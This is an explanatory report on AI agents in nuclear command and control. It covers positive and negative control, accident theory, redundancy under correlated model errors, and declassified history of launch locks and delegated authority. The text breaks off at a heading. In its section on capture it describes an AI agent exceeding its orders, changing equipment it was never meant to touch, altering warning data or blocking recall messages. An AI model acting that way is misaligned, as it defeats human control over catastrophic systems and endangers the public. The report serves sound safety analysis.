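# AI agents in nuclear command: reliable use and the prevention of unauthorized use

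## What nuclear command must do, and what an AI agent is

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the facilities, equipment, procedures and people through which a country's leaders receive warning of an attack and direct their nuclear forces. The system must carry every valid order to those forces, even during an attack, and prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without one. An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, accounts and networks, with little human direction at each step. Agents could affect how well the system meets both requirements if a military gave them access to its warning, command or communication networks. There is no public record of an agent operating inside a nuclear command system, so any judgment of their effects there has to start from how the system works and how agents differ from the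 automation already in it.

Most public detail about nuclear command concerns the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) reports that some estimates put the US architecture at 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) shows that arrangements vary by country. Russia, like the United States, runs a large network with Cold War origins under a single decision-maker. China has a simpler system with less old hardware to retrofit, while India and Pakistan place authority in collective bodies chaired by their prime ministers. The same paper cites a 2015 finding by congressional auditors that most US NC3 systems also serve conventional missions, so software adopted for conventional work may run on equipment that nuclear command also needs.

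### The five functions and the path of an order

The Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* requires NC3 to work "at all times and under all circumstances" and lists five essential functions. The department's handbook on nuclear matters gives these functions shorter names in its chapter *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*. Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, defines them more fully in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*.

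| Function in the 2022 review | Nearest handbook name | What the work consists of |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, warning and attack characterization | Situation monitoring | Collecting and assessing information on forces, possible targets and world events, including signs of a missile launch |
| Adaptive nuclear planning | Planning | Writing plans for the use of nuclear weapons and changing them |
| Decision-making conferencing | Decision-making | Connecting the president with senior advisers to review the situation and the options |
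| Receiving and executing presidential orders | Force direction | Carrying out decisions to use weapons, to stop, or to disable or destroy them |
| Management and direction of forces | Force management | Assigning, training, deploying, maintaining and supplying the forces |

The two lists cover the same functions, although the review puts the direction of forces in its last item. These functions are easiest to understand by tracing a single order.

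If a missile were launched from a distant site, infrared satellites would probably detect it first, and ground radars would track it later. Staff combine the sensor reports with intelligence. Automated displays then show the event, and operators confirm it by voice with the sensor sites. A person must then decide what the data mean. The commander of North American Aerospace Defense Command judges whether North America is under attack, and the commander of US Strategic Command does the same for other areas. The Department of Defense looks for two independent sources that rely on different physical principles, such as infrared light and radar, so that a fault specific to one kind of sensor should not produce a matching report from the other.

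The assessment goes to the president, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in an emergency conference. According to the Congressional Research Service's overview of launch authority, the advisers then explain the threat and the options. The president can choose a prepared plan from the satchel a military aide carries or, if time allows, ask Strategic Command for another. To give an order, the president confirms his or her identity with codes on a personal card and transmits the choice to the Pentagon and Strategic Command.

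The order then becomes an emergency action message, a short encrypted text. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes how the Pentagon's command center sends it over several routes at once, including satellite links and aircraft whose radio signals can reach submerged submarines. Crews check the message against sealed authenticators they already hold, and two people must act together. The crews of land-based missiles and submarines also need a code from outside before they can launch, according to *Nuclear Surety*, the chapter on safety and control in the Department of Defense's handbook. Some weapons also have a permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents arming until someone enters the correct code.

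All this may have to happen within minutes. A long-range missile from Russia could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast in half that time. Some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information and decide. This is the hardest case, and much of the argument for faster software depends on it. But a nuclear decision could also grow out of a conventional war over days or weeks, and a president who trusts U.S. submarines to survive an attack can choose to wait.

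### Authority and the equipment that carries it

US doctrine separates nuclear command and control (NC2), the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations, from NC3, the means of exercising it. The president alone holds that authority under a policy that the National Security Council adopted in 1948 and the Defense Department reaffirmed in a 2024 report to Congress, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons*. Neither Congress nor the military can overrule the president's order, although officers are bound to follow only legal orders and may press for changes to a doubtful one.

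General Mark Milley made the same distinction in a 2021 memorandum to Congress, when he was chairman of the Joint Chiefs. He described the chairman as part of the "chain of communication" for a nuclear order but outside the "chain of command". Under current policy, any AI agent in the system would belong only to the chain of communication and would have no authority to give orders. But the president decides based on the information the equipment delivers, and crews act on the message they receive, so an agent could still affect the outcome by changing, delaying or losing information. A rule that reserves the decision for a human settles who has authority, but does much less to settle what software may do to information before and after the decision.

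### Always and never

The two requirements at the start of this section have names. Positive control is the assurance that the forces will always carry out a valid order as given, and negative control is the assurance that nobody will ever use nuclear weapons without one. Hays treats the pair as the foundation of NC3. Insiders call it the always/never rule, which the Department of Defense applies to the weapon itself: it must always detonate on its target when the president has authorized it, and never in any other circumstances. (Officials sometimes use "positive control" more loosely, for secure custody of a weapon. Here it has only the narrower meaning.)

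The military tries to put numbers on both the "never" and the "always" requirements. For "never," the department's design rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of premature detonation over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, before the weapon receives its enabling and arming signals. For an accident such as a fire or a plane crash, the limit is one in a million. For "always," the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, a commentary on a Strategic Command testing instruction, describes a reliability measure for command procedures, the probability that crews will receive a valid message and take every step needed to commit a weapon. The figures for premature detonation concern the weapon's physics and electronics, and don't measure how likely a false order is to reach a crew or a false report to reach a president.

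The second possibility shows a limit of the rule. A president who orders a launch because of a false warning of attack has still given a valid order, and a crew that obeys it has broken neither half of the rule. Negative control guards against unauthorized use, but protection against mistaken use depends on the warning system and the judgment of the people in the conference. Officials most often propose using AI in these two areas.

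### From fixed automation to agents

Automation in nuclear warning is as old as the warning networks. The United States began work on the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, a computerized air defense network, in the early 1950s. Some automatic devices act with no human involvement, but that alone does not make them agents. For example, the Department of Defense fits certain weapons with an active protection system that senses an attempt to reach critical components and damages or destroys those components.

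The deciding factor is whether engineers have specified the behavior beforehand. The protection system has a fixed trigger and a fixed response, so testers can check that the trigger produces the response. US practice relies heavily on such checks. Warning and communication satellites go through a formal certification meant to show that they will perform exactly as intended. Hays writes that AI-enhanced and widely distributed systems already strain this approach.

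An AI agent's designers give it a goal and a set of tools but don't specify the steps. In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, a report from a Defense Department information center, Friar and Payne (2025) adopt a definition by Shavit and colleagues, under which an agentic system takes actions that keep contributing to a goal over an extended period, without anyone having specified its behavior in advance. They treat agency as a matter of degree. It increases with the complexity of the goal and the surroundings, the system's ability to adapt, and how far it can carry out work independently.

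The same features separate an agent from a model that only answers questions. A question-answering model returns text, and nothing else happens until a person acts on it. An agent can search a database, use what it finds to choose its next step, start a process on another machine and continue from the result. Both may use the same underlying model. They differ in the tools and permissions the model is given and in how often a person has to approve a step. These differences also make agents hard to confine. Shanahan thinks enforcing what advanced AI must not do will be far harder than directing it toward a task, and negative control consists almost entirely of such prohibitions.

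Analysts disagree about how close AI of any kind is to being used in nuclear command. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures, but that its spread into neighboring systems was all but certain. Two months earlier, Saltini and colleagues had judged it highly likely that integration was already under way. Their evidence is mainly public statements by General Anthony Cotton, who then headed Strategic Command, and research arrangements between AI companies and the US Energy Department and its nuclear laboratories. None of this shows AI in use in a command system. But Cotton did tell the Senate in March 2025 that there were opportunities to move toward adopting AI in "the nuclear systems architecture". That testimony makes Shanahan's statement about intentions look too strong,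 at least for the United States, although Cotton said nothing in it specifically about agents.

### Levels of access and the meaning of capture

What an agent could do to a command system depends first on its permissions, which fall into three levels:

- **Reading data.** The agent can open sensor reports, maintenance records or message logs, but it cannot change them, and no decision-maker relies on its output. The main danger at this level is the exposure of secrets.
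- **Advising people.** The agent's output goes to someone who decides what to do with it. It might summarize warning data or draft options for a planner. Any effect on the forces has to pass through that person's judgment.
- **Acting on a network.** The agent can send messages, change settings or reroute traffic without a person performing the step. Saltini and colleagues see a growing role for AI in moving command information along whichever paths remain open during an attack, because people cannot do this at machine speed. An agent in that role would need this third level of access.

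In practice the levels can overlap. An agent that writes directly to a warning display is acting on a network, even if it is called an adviser. An adviser can also influence a decision indirectly. Shanahan warns that nuclear decision-makers may not know that AI in an intelligence or conventional system has shaped the information they see, so a list of the software inside NC3 would miss some of the software that influences it.

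The common danger in all of this is capture, which occurs when a person or program gains power to direct, alter or block a command system without the authority to do so. Stealing a launch order is one example. Someone who could alter warning data, and so lead a president to give a valid order for a false reason, would also have captured part of the system. Accidents, such as a storm cutting a cable, are not capture because no one gains power from them.

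Capture can come from several sources. An outside intruder, such as a foreign intelligence service, may break into a network. Digital equipment has made this a more pressing concern. In December 2024 the Defense Department reissued its standards for nuclear weapon safety and control to account for digital threats, and an official said in the department's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards* that the standards had not changed in substance since 1960. An insider may abuse legitimate access. A supplier that builds or maintains part of the system may deliberately introduce a flaw or pass on one that someone else planted. Hays notes that the older analog systems either did not have today's supply chain problems or had them in a different form. With AI, the suppliers include the company that trained the model.

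The fourth source is an agent that exceeds its orders. For example, an agent told to keep a communication link open might change the settings of equipment that its operators never meant it to touch. This can happen without an enemy or any intent to harm. Such an agent most resembles an insider, because it works from inside with a valid account, but the defenses against insiders assume that they are human. The Department of Defense screens people for nuclear duties through background investigations, medical evaluations and personal interviews, and its two-person rule requires each person to be able to recognize an incorrect or unauthorized act by the other. None of these checks transfers readily to a program. Two copies of the same model might well make the same mistake and so offer little check on each other. The sources can also combine, as when an intruder manipulates an agent that a supplier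 built.

Blocking a valid order is also a form of capture. If an intruder or an agent could stop a message from reaching the forces, the president would still have the authority to command but not the means. The US Department of Energy order *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026), approved on August 5, requires protection against both "deliberate unauthorized use" and "denial of authorized use". NC3 must carry orders to stop as well as orders to launch. Bombers can turn back if a recall reaches them. If something blocked that recall, the crews might use weapons that the president no longer wanted used, and one act of interference would have defeated both positive and negative control.

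## Theory: why reliable use and prevention of unauthorized use conflict

Many safeguards that strengthen negative control weaken positive control. Requiring a second code makes it harder for a disloyal crew to fire, but it also adds a way for a valid order to fail. Officers who hold their own codes can still act after an attack has destroyed the capital, but they can also act without authorization. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992). Feaver studied the United States, but every nuclear state faces a version of the dilemma because valid and invalid orders would travel through the same people, codes and communication links.

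### Assertive and delegative control

Feaver described two ways of managing the dilemma. Under assertive control, political leaders keep a tight central hold on the weapons and the decision to use them, which favors "never". Under delegative control, they pass authority down to military commanders, which favors "always". Real states fall somewhere between. To place them, Arceneaux (2015), in *Rethinking Command & Control Systems in Emerging Nuclear Nations*, looked at whether a state stores its warheads apart from its missiles, whether it fits technical locks such as permissive action links, and whether officers must follow written procedures in a crisis or may use their own judgment.

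Written procedures are a form of central control because leaders decide in advance what people in the field will do. An AI agent chooses its own steps, so a command that gives one access to its network has delegated the ability to act, rather than the authority, even if it never meant to. *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3* (Narang, 2019) defines delegation as ceding the ability to use nuclear weapons, regardless of who has the authority.

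In a 1992 article on new nuclear states, Feaver proposed that two conditions influence whether leaders delegate control of nuclear weapons or keep it themselves. One is time-urgency, or how much leaders need the arsenal ready for immediate use. It increases if they think war is likely, if an enemy could destroy their weapons or command system quickly, or if their strategy calls for early use. Checks take time, so urgency favors delegation. The other is civilian leaders' relationship with the military. Feaver expected leaders to delegate to a professional military that stays out of politics, and to keep tight control if they feared a coup.

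Arceneaux tested both ideas on India and Pakistan and found the opposite of the predicted pattern in civil-military relations. India's military has never attempted a coup, yet civilians there keep custody of the warheads, separate from the missiles and aircraft. Pakistan's army has seized power several times, and it used its political strength to keep control of weapons that it can assemble quickly. Time-urgency did not explain the difference either, since each country faced a stronger rival and they share a border, but their systems differ greatly.

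That test left out one part of Feaver's definition, the purpose of the arsenal, on which India and Pakistan differ greatly. Indian doctrine provides for retaliation. Narang explains that Pakistan plans to use nuclear weapons first if India attacks with conventional forces, so it needs weapons on the battlefield that still work when communications fail. Time-urgency may therefore explain more than Arceneaux allowed, although two countries are too few to settle the question.

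Narang also objects to sorting states into two categories. Someone other than the head of state has to fire the weapon, so every state delegates eventually, and states differ in when they do it. The United States delegated in peacetime during the Cold War, and Britain still does with its missile submarines. Pakistan probably keeps tight control in peacetime and would delegate early in a crisis. China seems to wait until very late, possibly until after it has absorbed a nuclear strike. If contact with the leadership is lost at a given moment, this timing determines whether the force fails safe (nobody can fire) or fails deadly (whoever holds the weapons can fire).

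Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that early handover makes nuclear use more likely even if neither side crosses a declared red line. A command could make a similar shift with an AI agent, limiting it to reading data in peacetime and widening its permissions in a crisis, when staff would have the least time to check its work.

Delegation also strains civilian control, which Feaver and Geers (2017), in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, add to "always" and "never" to make a "trilemma". They study predelegation, in which a president authorizes commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. It is cheap, and it works even if an enemy kills the president. But a commander who has to act after losing all contact with the president must already hold everything that a legitimate order requires,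 so subordinates could not recognize an unauthorized order from that commander. The remaining protection is the commander's integrity, on which the nuclear establishment spends a great deal. An AI agent that could keep orders flowing after the leaders were cut off would need comparable powers, and there is no established way to vouch for its integrity.

### The vulnerability of command

Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, argued that leaders could not count on surviving an attack with working communications. If they could, the dilemma would be much milder. Cold War strategists mostly compared the numbers of weapons that would survive a first strike, but Blair (1985), in *Strategic Command and Control*, examined the system that would carry the warning and the orders. He concluded that its weakness ruled out effective retaliation and gave the Soviet Union an incentive to strike first.

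*MAD Fiction* (Blair, 2014), a review of a history of nuclear accidents, describes declassified US studies that found a small number of Soviet weapons could kill US leaders and destroy their means of sending orders, an outcome known as decapitation. Governments could respond to this risk by predelegating authority, automating retaliation or adopting launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an attack and before any warhead has landed. Each measure makes retaliation more certain by removing time or people that might stop a mistake. General Lee Butler, a former commander of US strategic forces, said planners had built "a system structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch". Blair thought that even these measures left enough doubt about retaliation for planners on both sides to prefer striking first in a crisis.

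Tight control did not resolve the conflict between reliable use and the prevention of unauthorized use. Blair (1993) judged in *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* that the Soviet Union generally controlled its forces more closely than the United States did, but that its command system was also highly vulnerable.

Other analysts have doubted that decapitation could succeed. *NC3 Is There a Ghost in the Machine* (2018) summarizes an estimate that some command links would survive a Soviet attack and that the US would retaliate massively, even if late. But this estimate relies on "surviving, self-directed elements" of the force, meaning units that can act without direction from the top. It therefore supports "always" only by assuming a good deal of delegation, which makes "never" harder to guarantee.

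Blair wanted near-term improvements to keep command from collapsing under a first strike, followed in the long term by a posture in which the United States would wait at least 24 hours before retaliating. A force that can wait a day has no need to launch on warning and little need for software that saves a few minutes. The case for AI in warning and decision support therefore depends partly on an earlier choice between investing in speed and in the ability to survive a first strike.

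### Accidents in complex systems

Paul Bracken, another scholar of nuclear command, was more concerned with how its parts affect one another. An army can lose a unit and fight on because its parts are loosely connected. In a nuclear force, one enemy submarine near the coast may threaten the bomber bases and the national leadership at the same time, so planners connect sensors, headquarters and weapons closely. In *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces*, written in the late 1980s, Bracken warned that a small disturbance could then spread through the whole system. He thought checks and backups had made war from any single fault much less likely than 25 years earlier. He saw more danger in several events happening close together during a crisis, when going on alert removes some of the checks.

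He gave an example from November 1956, when the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising coincided. In one night, US headquarters received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, a hundred Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down and a Soviet fleet on the move. The "jets" were swans, the fighters were a much smaller escort for Syria's president, the bomber had a mechanical fault and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise. Each report was easy to explain later, but they all seemed more credible because they arrived together.

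Bracken's argument closely resembles one that the sociologist Charles Perrow made about industrial technology in *Normal Accidents* (1984). Perrow argued that a system with both interactive complexity and tight coupling will sooner or later have an accident in which several small failures combine. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. Tight coupling means that one step follows another quickly, with little slack in which to intervene. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they arise from the system's structure, even if they are very rare.

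Perrow also argued that the usual remedies for complexity and tight coupling contradict each other. People running a complex system need to be free to investigate and improvise on the spot, but a tightly coupled system leaves no time for discussion, so it requires central control and strict obedience to procedure. An organization cannot fully have both, a problem close to Feaver's choice between delegative and assertive control.

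Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at Berkeley came to a more hopeful view by studying aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electric power operations, which handled dangerous technology with few serious accidents. Leaders there put safety first, trained people constantly, provided backups and studied errors. Authority could also shift, as on carriers, which ran as strict hierarchies in routine conditions but left decisions during flight operations to the people with the most relevant knowledge. Even a junior sailor could stop a landing. According to this view, known as high-reliability theory, a well-run organization can avoid much of Perrow's contradiction.

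Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of US nuclear forces in the Cold War. He considered these forces a hard test for Perrow's theory because they had ample money, strict discipline and strong reasons to avoid accidents. Sagan nevertheless found a series of close calls, including the false warnings of 1979 and 1980, and concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the record better. He added a political point, that military organizations had their own interests and sometimes explained errors away to protect their reputations.

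*NC3 in a Multipolar Nuclear World* (Bracken, 2019) recounts an episode that supports Sagan on this point. In 1961 the military assured Robert McNamara, the new secretary of defense, that its nuclear forces were safe and secure. McNamara sent an assistant to visit the sites, and the assistant found widespread violations of the two-person rule and badly implemented locks on warheads.

La Porte replied in 1994 that Sagan had misrepresented the Berkeley group, which had never promised freedom from accidents. The group had asked how some organizations did so much better than expected, and La Porte saw no need to choose between that question and Perrow's. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins later objected that complexity and coupling are too loosely defined to measure, and that ordinary management failures caused many of the accidents that Perrow's theory was supposed to explain.

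*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson and colleagues, 2009) argues that both sides of the debate confuse reliability with safety. A part can do exactly what its specification requires and still contribute to a disaster if the specification is wrong for the situation. *NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability* (Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues, 2019), the report of a 2019 workshop on nuclear command, similarly notes that catastrophic accidents can happen even when no component has failed. An AI agent could likewise pass every test of its assigned task and still cause harm by pursuing that task in circumstances its designers had not considered.

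The historical record cannot settle the dispute. By Bracken's figures, US commands dealt safely with about 1,500 false alarms from 1979 through 1982. A high-reliability theorist can count these as successes, and a follower of Perrow as 1,500 chances for a worse combination of events. The absence of a disaster is also weak evidence about the size of the risk. In the roughly 80 years since the first nuclear weapons, there has been no publicly known accidental or unauthorized nuclear explosion. If the risk were independent and equal each year, that record would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with any annual probability from zero to about 3.7%. At 3.7% a year, the chance of at least one such explosion over the next 80 years would be 95%.

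Agents could change both of Perrow's properties. They would add interactions that nobody had specified and, by acting faster than people, remove some of the slack. They might also help the kind of organization La Porte studied, for instance by noticing small faults that tired staff miss, but this would depend on how well the staff could follow and correct the agents' work.

### Redundancy and shared errors

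Backups are the most common answer to unreliable parts, and Sagan questioned them too. In *The Limits of Safety* he examined the 1968 crash of a US bomber near the early-warning radar base at Thule, Greenland. The bomber was itself a backup, because its crew could report whether the base was still there if communications with the base failed. But if the plane had crashed into the base, commanders would have lost both sources of information at once and might have taken the silence for an attack.

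Sagan generalized the argument in a 2004 article on guarding nuclear facilities. An added safeguard can create its own danger, since each extra guard might be a thief. People may take less care if they think someone else will catch their mistakes. Leaders who feel safer may also accept more risk elsewhere. An agent that a command installs as a second check on its messages would raise the same concerns. It would be another account with access, and it would give staff a reason to check less carefully.

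A simple calculation shows what redundancy can achieve and what it requires. Suppose, purely for illustration and not as a description of any real system, that a channel misses 10% of valid orders and passes 1% of spurious ones. Designers can add channels and decide how many must agree before crews act.

| Arrangement | Valid order missed | Spurious order passed |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 10% | 1% |
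| Two independent channels, either suffices | 1% | 1.99% |
| Two independent channels, both must agree | 19% | 0.01% |
| Three independent channels, two must agree | 2.8% | About 0.03% |
| Three channels that run the same AI model and err together, two must agree | 10% | 1% |

Adding a second channel reduces one kind of error and increases the other, whether either channel suffices or both must agree. In this example, each channel independently misses 10% of valid orders and passes 1% of spurious ones. If either channel suffices, a valid order fails only when both miss it, which happens 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of the time. But a spurious order has two chances to get through, so the share that does almost doubles, to 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. If both channels must agree, that share falls to 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%, but either channel can block a valid order, so the share of valid orders missed rises to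 1 − 0.9², or 19%.

With a third channel, a valid order fails only if at least two of the three miss it, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. The same formula gives about 0.03% for spurious orders. Both rates are lower than those of a single channel. "Always" and "never" therefore conflict for a given set of equipment, but a designer can improve both at once by adding enough independent channels.

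The improvement depends on the channels making errors independently. If all three run the same AI model and make the same mistakes at the same time, the rates return to 10% and 1%. This is a common-mode failure, in which one shared cause defeats several supposedly independent safeguards at once. A staff that assumed the three votes were independent would underestimate the rate of spurious orders by a factor of more than 30.

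Even if only a tenth of each channel's errors come from a cause that affects all three, the two-of-three arrangement misses 3.3% of valid orders and passes 0.12% of spurious ones. That spurious rate is about four times the rate for independent channels. Adding more channels of the same kind could never bring it below 0.1%, because the shared cause would produce the same error in all of them.

Separately developed software tends to share errors. In an experiment John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported in 1986, programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of one program from the same specification. Over a million test cases, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Kim and colleagues found a similar problem when they compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions,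 when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. None of these tests involved command messages, but they make it unsafe to assume that models from separate suppliers will fail independently. Warning staff already guard against shared faults by comparing sensors that use different physical principles, but the equivalent for AI models that have learned from much the same text is unclear.

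For independent channels of this kind, a looser rule always means fewer missed orders and more spurious ones, whatever the particular figures. The size of the trade-off depends on error rates and on the amount of sharing. No government publishes either for its command system, and governments may not know them well themselves. Hayes and colleagues report a view from the workshop that outsiders would be shocked by how little capacity exists to model the ways current nuclear command systems could fail.

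An error rate of 1% in one column of the table is also not equivalent to 1% in the other, because a valid launch order may never come, while a spurious signal could arise on any day. The calculation doesn't show how many missed orders a country should accept to prevent one false order, which is a political judgment. Davis (2019) argues in *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System* that US modernization should put more weight on assuring control and on avoiding accidents and unwise use.

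### Nuclear command as a trusted computing base

The computer security concept of a trusted computing base can help identify which parts of a command system must work correctly for these requirements to hold. The base consists of the parts of a computer system that enforce its security policy, and engineers try to keep it small so that they can examine all of it. Avin and Amadae (2019), in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, apply the idea to nuclear deterrence. They assume a policy with an "always" part, under which authorized people can detect a threat that calls for a nuclear response and launch that response, and a "never" part, under which unauthorized people cannot launch. The trusted base then includes every system whose malfunction or compromise would undermine the policy.

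This base is large and includes critical warning and intelligence systems as well as the equipment that carries orders. Avin and Amadae also worry about less central systems, such as relay satellites and the simulators that planners use to test strategies, because AI is more likely to be used there and these systems often receive less security scrutiny. They concede that it can be hard to trace how a compromised peripheral system could lead to an unauthorized launch or block a valid one. They show that such systems deserve attention but do not estimate the danger.

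A learned component makes the base harder to trust for two reasons. First, when programmers write a system as rules, other people can read and check them. With machine learning, developers specify and test the learning procedure, but they cannot examine the resulting behavior to the same degree. In 2019, researchers also knew that specially designed inputs could make many learned models err, but they had no robust remedy. Second, security engineers protect critical software by limiting its functions and sources of input. Software that has to act on its own in a complicated setting needs many of both, so the usual protections would make it much less useful.

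The argument applies more strongly to AI agents than to the systems Avin and Amadae had in mind. If an agent can alter or send command messages without an independent check, the trusted base expands to include the agent, its model, the company that trained the model and any document that can influence the agent's actions.

Avin and Amadae recommended keeping autonomy and machine learning out of nuclear command, especially the parts closest to decisions, but accepted machine learning for monitoring supply chains and other infrastructure. An analysis published by The Republic of Agora (2025) argues that nuclear command needs worst-case guarantees, not just good average performance, because a small error could be catastrophic. Verification has improved since Avin and Amadae wrote, and the analysis reports that it is becoming possible to prove, for some classes of AI problem, that a system will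 never fail under standard operating conditions.

Such a proof requires an exact statement of correct behavior, which is difficult to write for an agent with an open-ended goal, and a nuclear attack would fall outside standard operating conditions. Engineers could instead keep the agent outside the trusted base by sending all its output through a simpler program that they can fully verify. That program would have to reject anything it could not confirm as valid. If it were strict enough to stop every false message, it might also stop a genuine one that arrived damaged or in an unexpected form during an attack.

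## Declassified history: locks, delegated authority and automatic backup systems

Long before anyone proposed using AI, nuclear states had to manage the conflict between always being able to use their weapons when ordered and never allowing unauthorized use. The United States put locks on weapons, but its presidents also authorized some commanders to use them without a presidential order. Britain relied on its submarine crews, and the Soviet Union built a backup system that could deliver a launch order after the country's leaders had died.

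### Permissive action links

By the late 1950s the United States had stationed nuclear weapons in Europe for allied forces to use in a war. American troops kept formal custody of them. In late 1960 members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured NATO bases and found allied aircraft on alert with US bombs aboard and a single American sentry on guard. They worried that an allied officer or the leader of a coup could take a weapon. Moving the bombs into American storage would have reduced this danger, but it would also have delayed their use. With a coded lock, a weapon could stay on the aircraft while Americans kept the code.

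President Kennedy ordered locks for US weapons in NATO in June 1962. The *Document Library* of President and the Bomb, an online collection of papers on presidential control of nuclear weapons, lists a March 1963 paper that gave the project "highest national priority". It also lists an August 1963 paper on a permissive link for Minuteman, a long-range missile based in the United States. Distrust of foreign forces had first prompted the locks, but no ally had access to Minuteman. Within 14 months of Kennedy's order, officials were therefore considering locks as a check on American crews.

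Many officers resisted the locks. Their main objection was that a faulty lock or a missing code could stop a valid order, according to Peter Stein and Peter Feaver's 1987 history, *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons*. Some also resented the implied distrust.

The idea spread anyway, though it took decades to reach every part of the US force, and the Soviet Union adopted it too. In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, Blair (1993) reported that the Soviet general staff held "unlock" codes to keep lower units from launching without authority. But he added that the locks did not restrain the high command of either military. The US and Russian armed forces had custody of every code required for an all-out strike, although many people believed they needed codes from their presidents before they could physically attack. The locks protected against a disloyal crew or a thief, but restraining a disloyal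 high command still depended on law, discipline and the officers themselves.

### The dispute over the Minuteman codes

A lock also provides little control if the people it is meant to restrain know the code. Blair claimed that this was true of Minuteman. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004), he recalled asking Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defense, about the locks on the Minuteman force, which grew to 1,000 missiles in McNamara's time. McNamara was confident that he had gotten them installed. Blair replied that the Air Force had installed them but set the code to eight zeros, which every crew knew. According to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014), Blair dated the practice from 1962 to 1977 and thought the Air Force worried more about obstacles to a timely launch than about an unauthorized one.

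When the House Armed Services Committee asked, the Air Force replied that no code of eight zeros had ever enabled a Minuteman missile. Blair (2015) disputed this with the Air Force's own documents. A 1973 technical manual gave zeros as the normal setting. An official history of Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, described a 1977 change that removed the enabling code from the underground launch centers, ending their "independent launch capability". After that, crews would receive the code only as part of a launch order.

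The passage Blair quotes from the history doesn't mention zeros, but it supports his more important claim that until 1977 the launch centers contained everything their crews physically needed to fire. The evidence for the zeros comes from the manual and the memory of former crew members. Blair could speak from experience for only part of the period, since the National Park Service dates his Air Force service to 1972–1974. Still, the denial is hard to reconcile with the manual unless the Air Force meant something narrow by "enable".

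Kennedy's 1962 directive is also a weaker standard for judging the Air Force than Blair suggested, because its title refers to weapons in NATO and the paper on Minuteman came a year later. The Air Force may have defied the policy's purpose without violating the directive.

### The two-person rule

Strategic Air Command made the 1977 change to save money by employing fewer missile crews, which had little to do with Kennedy's concerns. The remaining crews would be on duty more often, so the command decided to let one member of each pair sleep during a shift. That conflicted with the two-person rule, which requires two people to watch each other whenever anyone is near nuclear weapons or their controls. An external code compensated for having only one person awake.

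The rule supports negative control because one disloyal or confused person cannot act alone. It also weakens positive control, since one person who is absent, ill or unwilling can hold up a valid order. The Air Force reduced this problem by giving crews overlapping duties, so other crews could act if one did not. Blair's crew was responsible for 10 missiles and served as a backup for 40 more.

The rule's effectiveness is less certain, because crews did not always follow it. Blair writes that crews slept on duty for years before the Air Force allowed it, and that the service ignored this and many other shortcuts. He also cites a list, obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, of nearly 1,500 reportable incidents with Air Force nuclear weapons from 2009 to 2013. The incidents included mechanical faults in handling equipment as well as deliberate breaches of safety rules, so the total does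 not measure how often people broke rules, but the list does show that a written procedure is poor evidence of what people did.

### Submarines without locks

Locks were hardest to justify on missile submarines, because a submerged crew may receive messages slowly or not at all. If an attack destroyed the transmitters before the code arrived, a lock would disarm the force a country most expects to survive. For most of the Cold War, US submarines therefore carried no lock that needed a code from shore. The Navy relied on message authentication and on procedures that required many people aboard to cooperate in a launch. That changed after the 1994 Nuclear Posture Review called for coded control devices on the submarines by 1997.

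Britain made the opposite choice and has kept to it. In 2007 the BBC program *Newsnight* reported on archived papers from the 1960s, when the government's chief scientific adviser, Solly Zuckerman, urged ministers to adopt permissive action links. The Royal Navy objected that it would be insulting to suggest its officers might disobey clear orders. The program also reported that the commander of a British Trident submarine can still launch without a code from shore. As on US submarines, several officers must take part in the launch procedure.

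British prime ministers write a "letter of last resort" for each submarine's commander, who opens it only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the government. The letter may order retaliation, forbid it, or leave the choice to the commander. Officials destroy it unread when the prime minister leaves office.

No missing code can block a valid British order, and the letter can convey a political decision even after the person who made it has died. But negative control then depends almost entirely on the crew. Anything the letter orders is authorized, so the danger to negative control comes from a crew wrongly concluding that its government no longer exists.

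### Advance delegation in the United States

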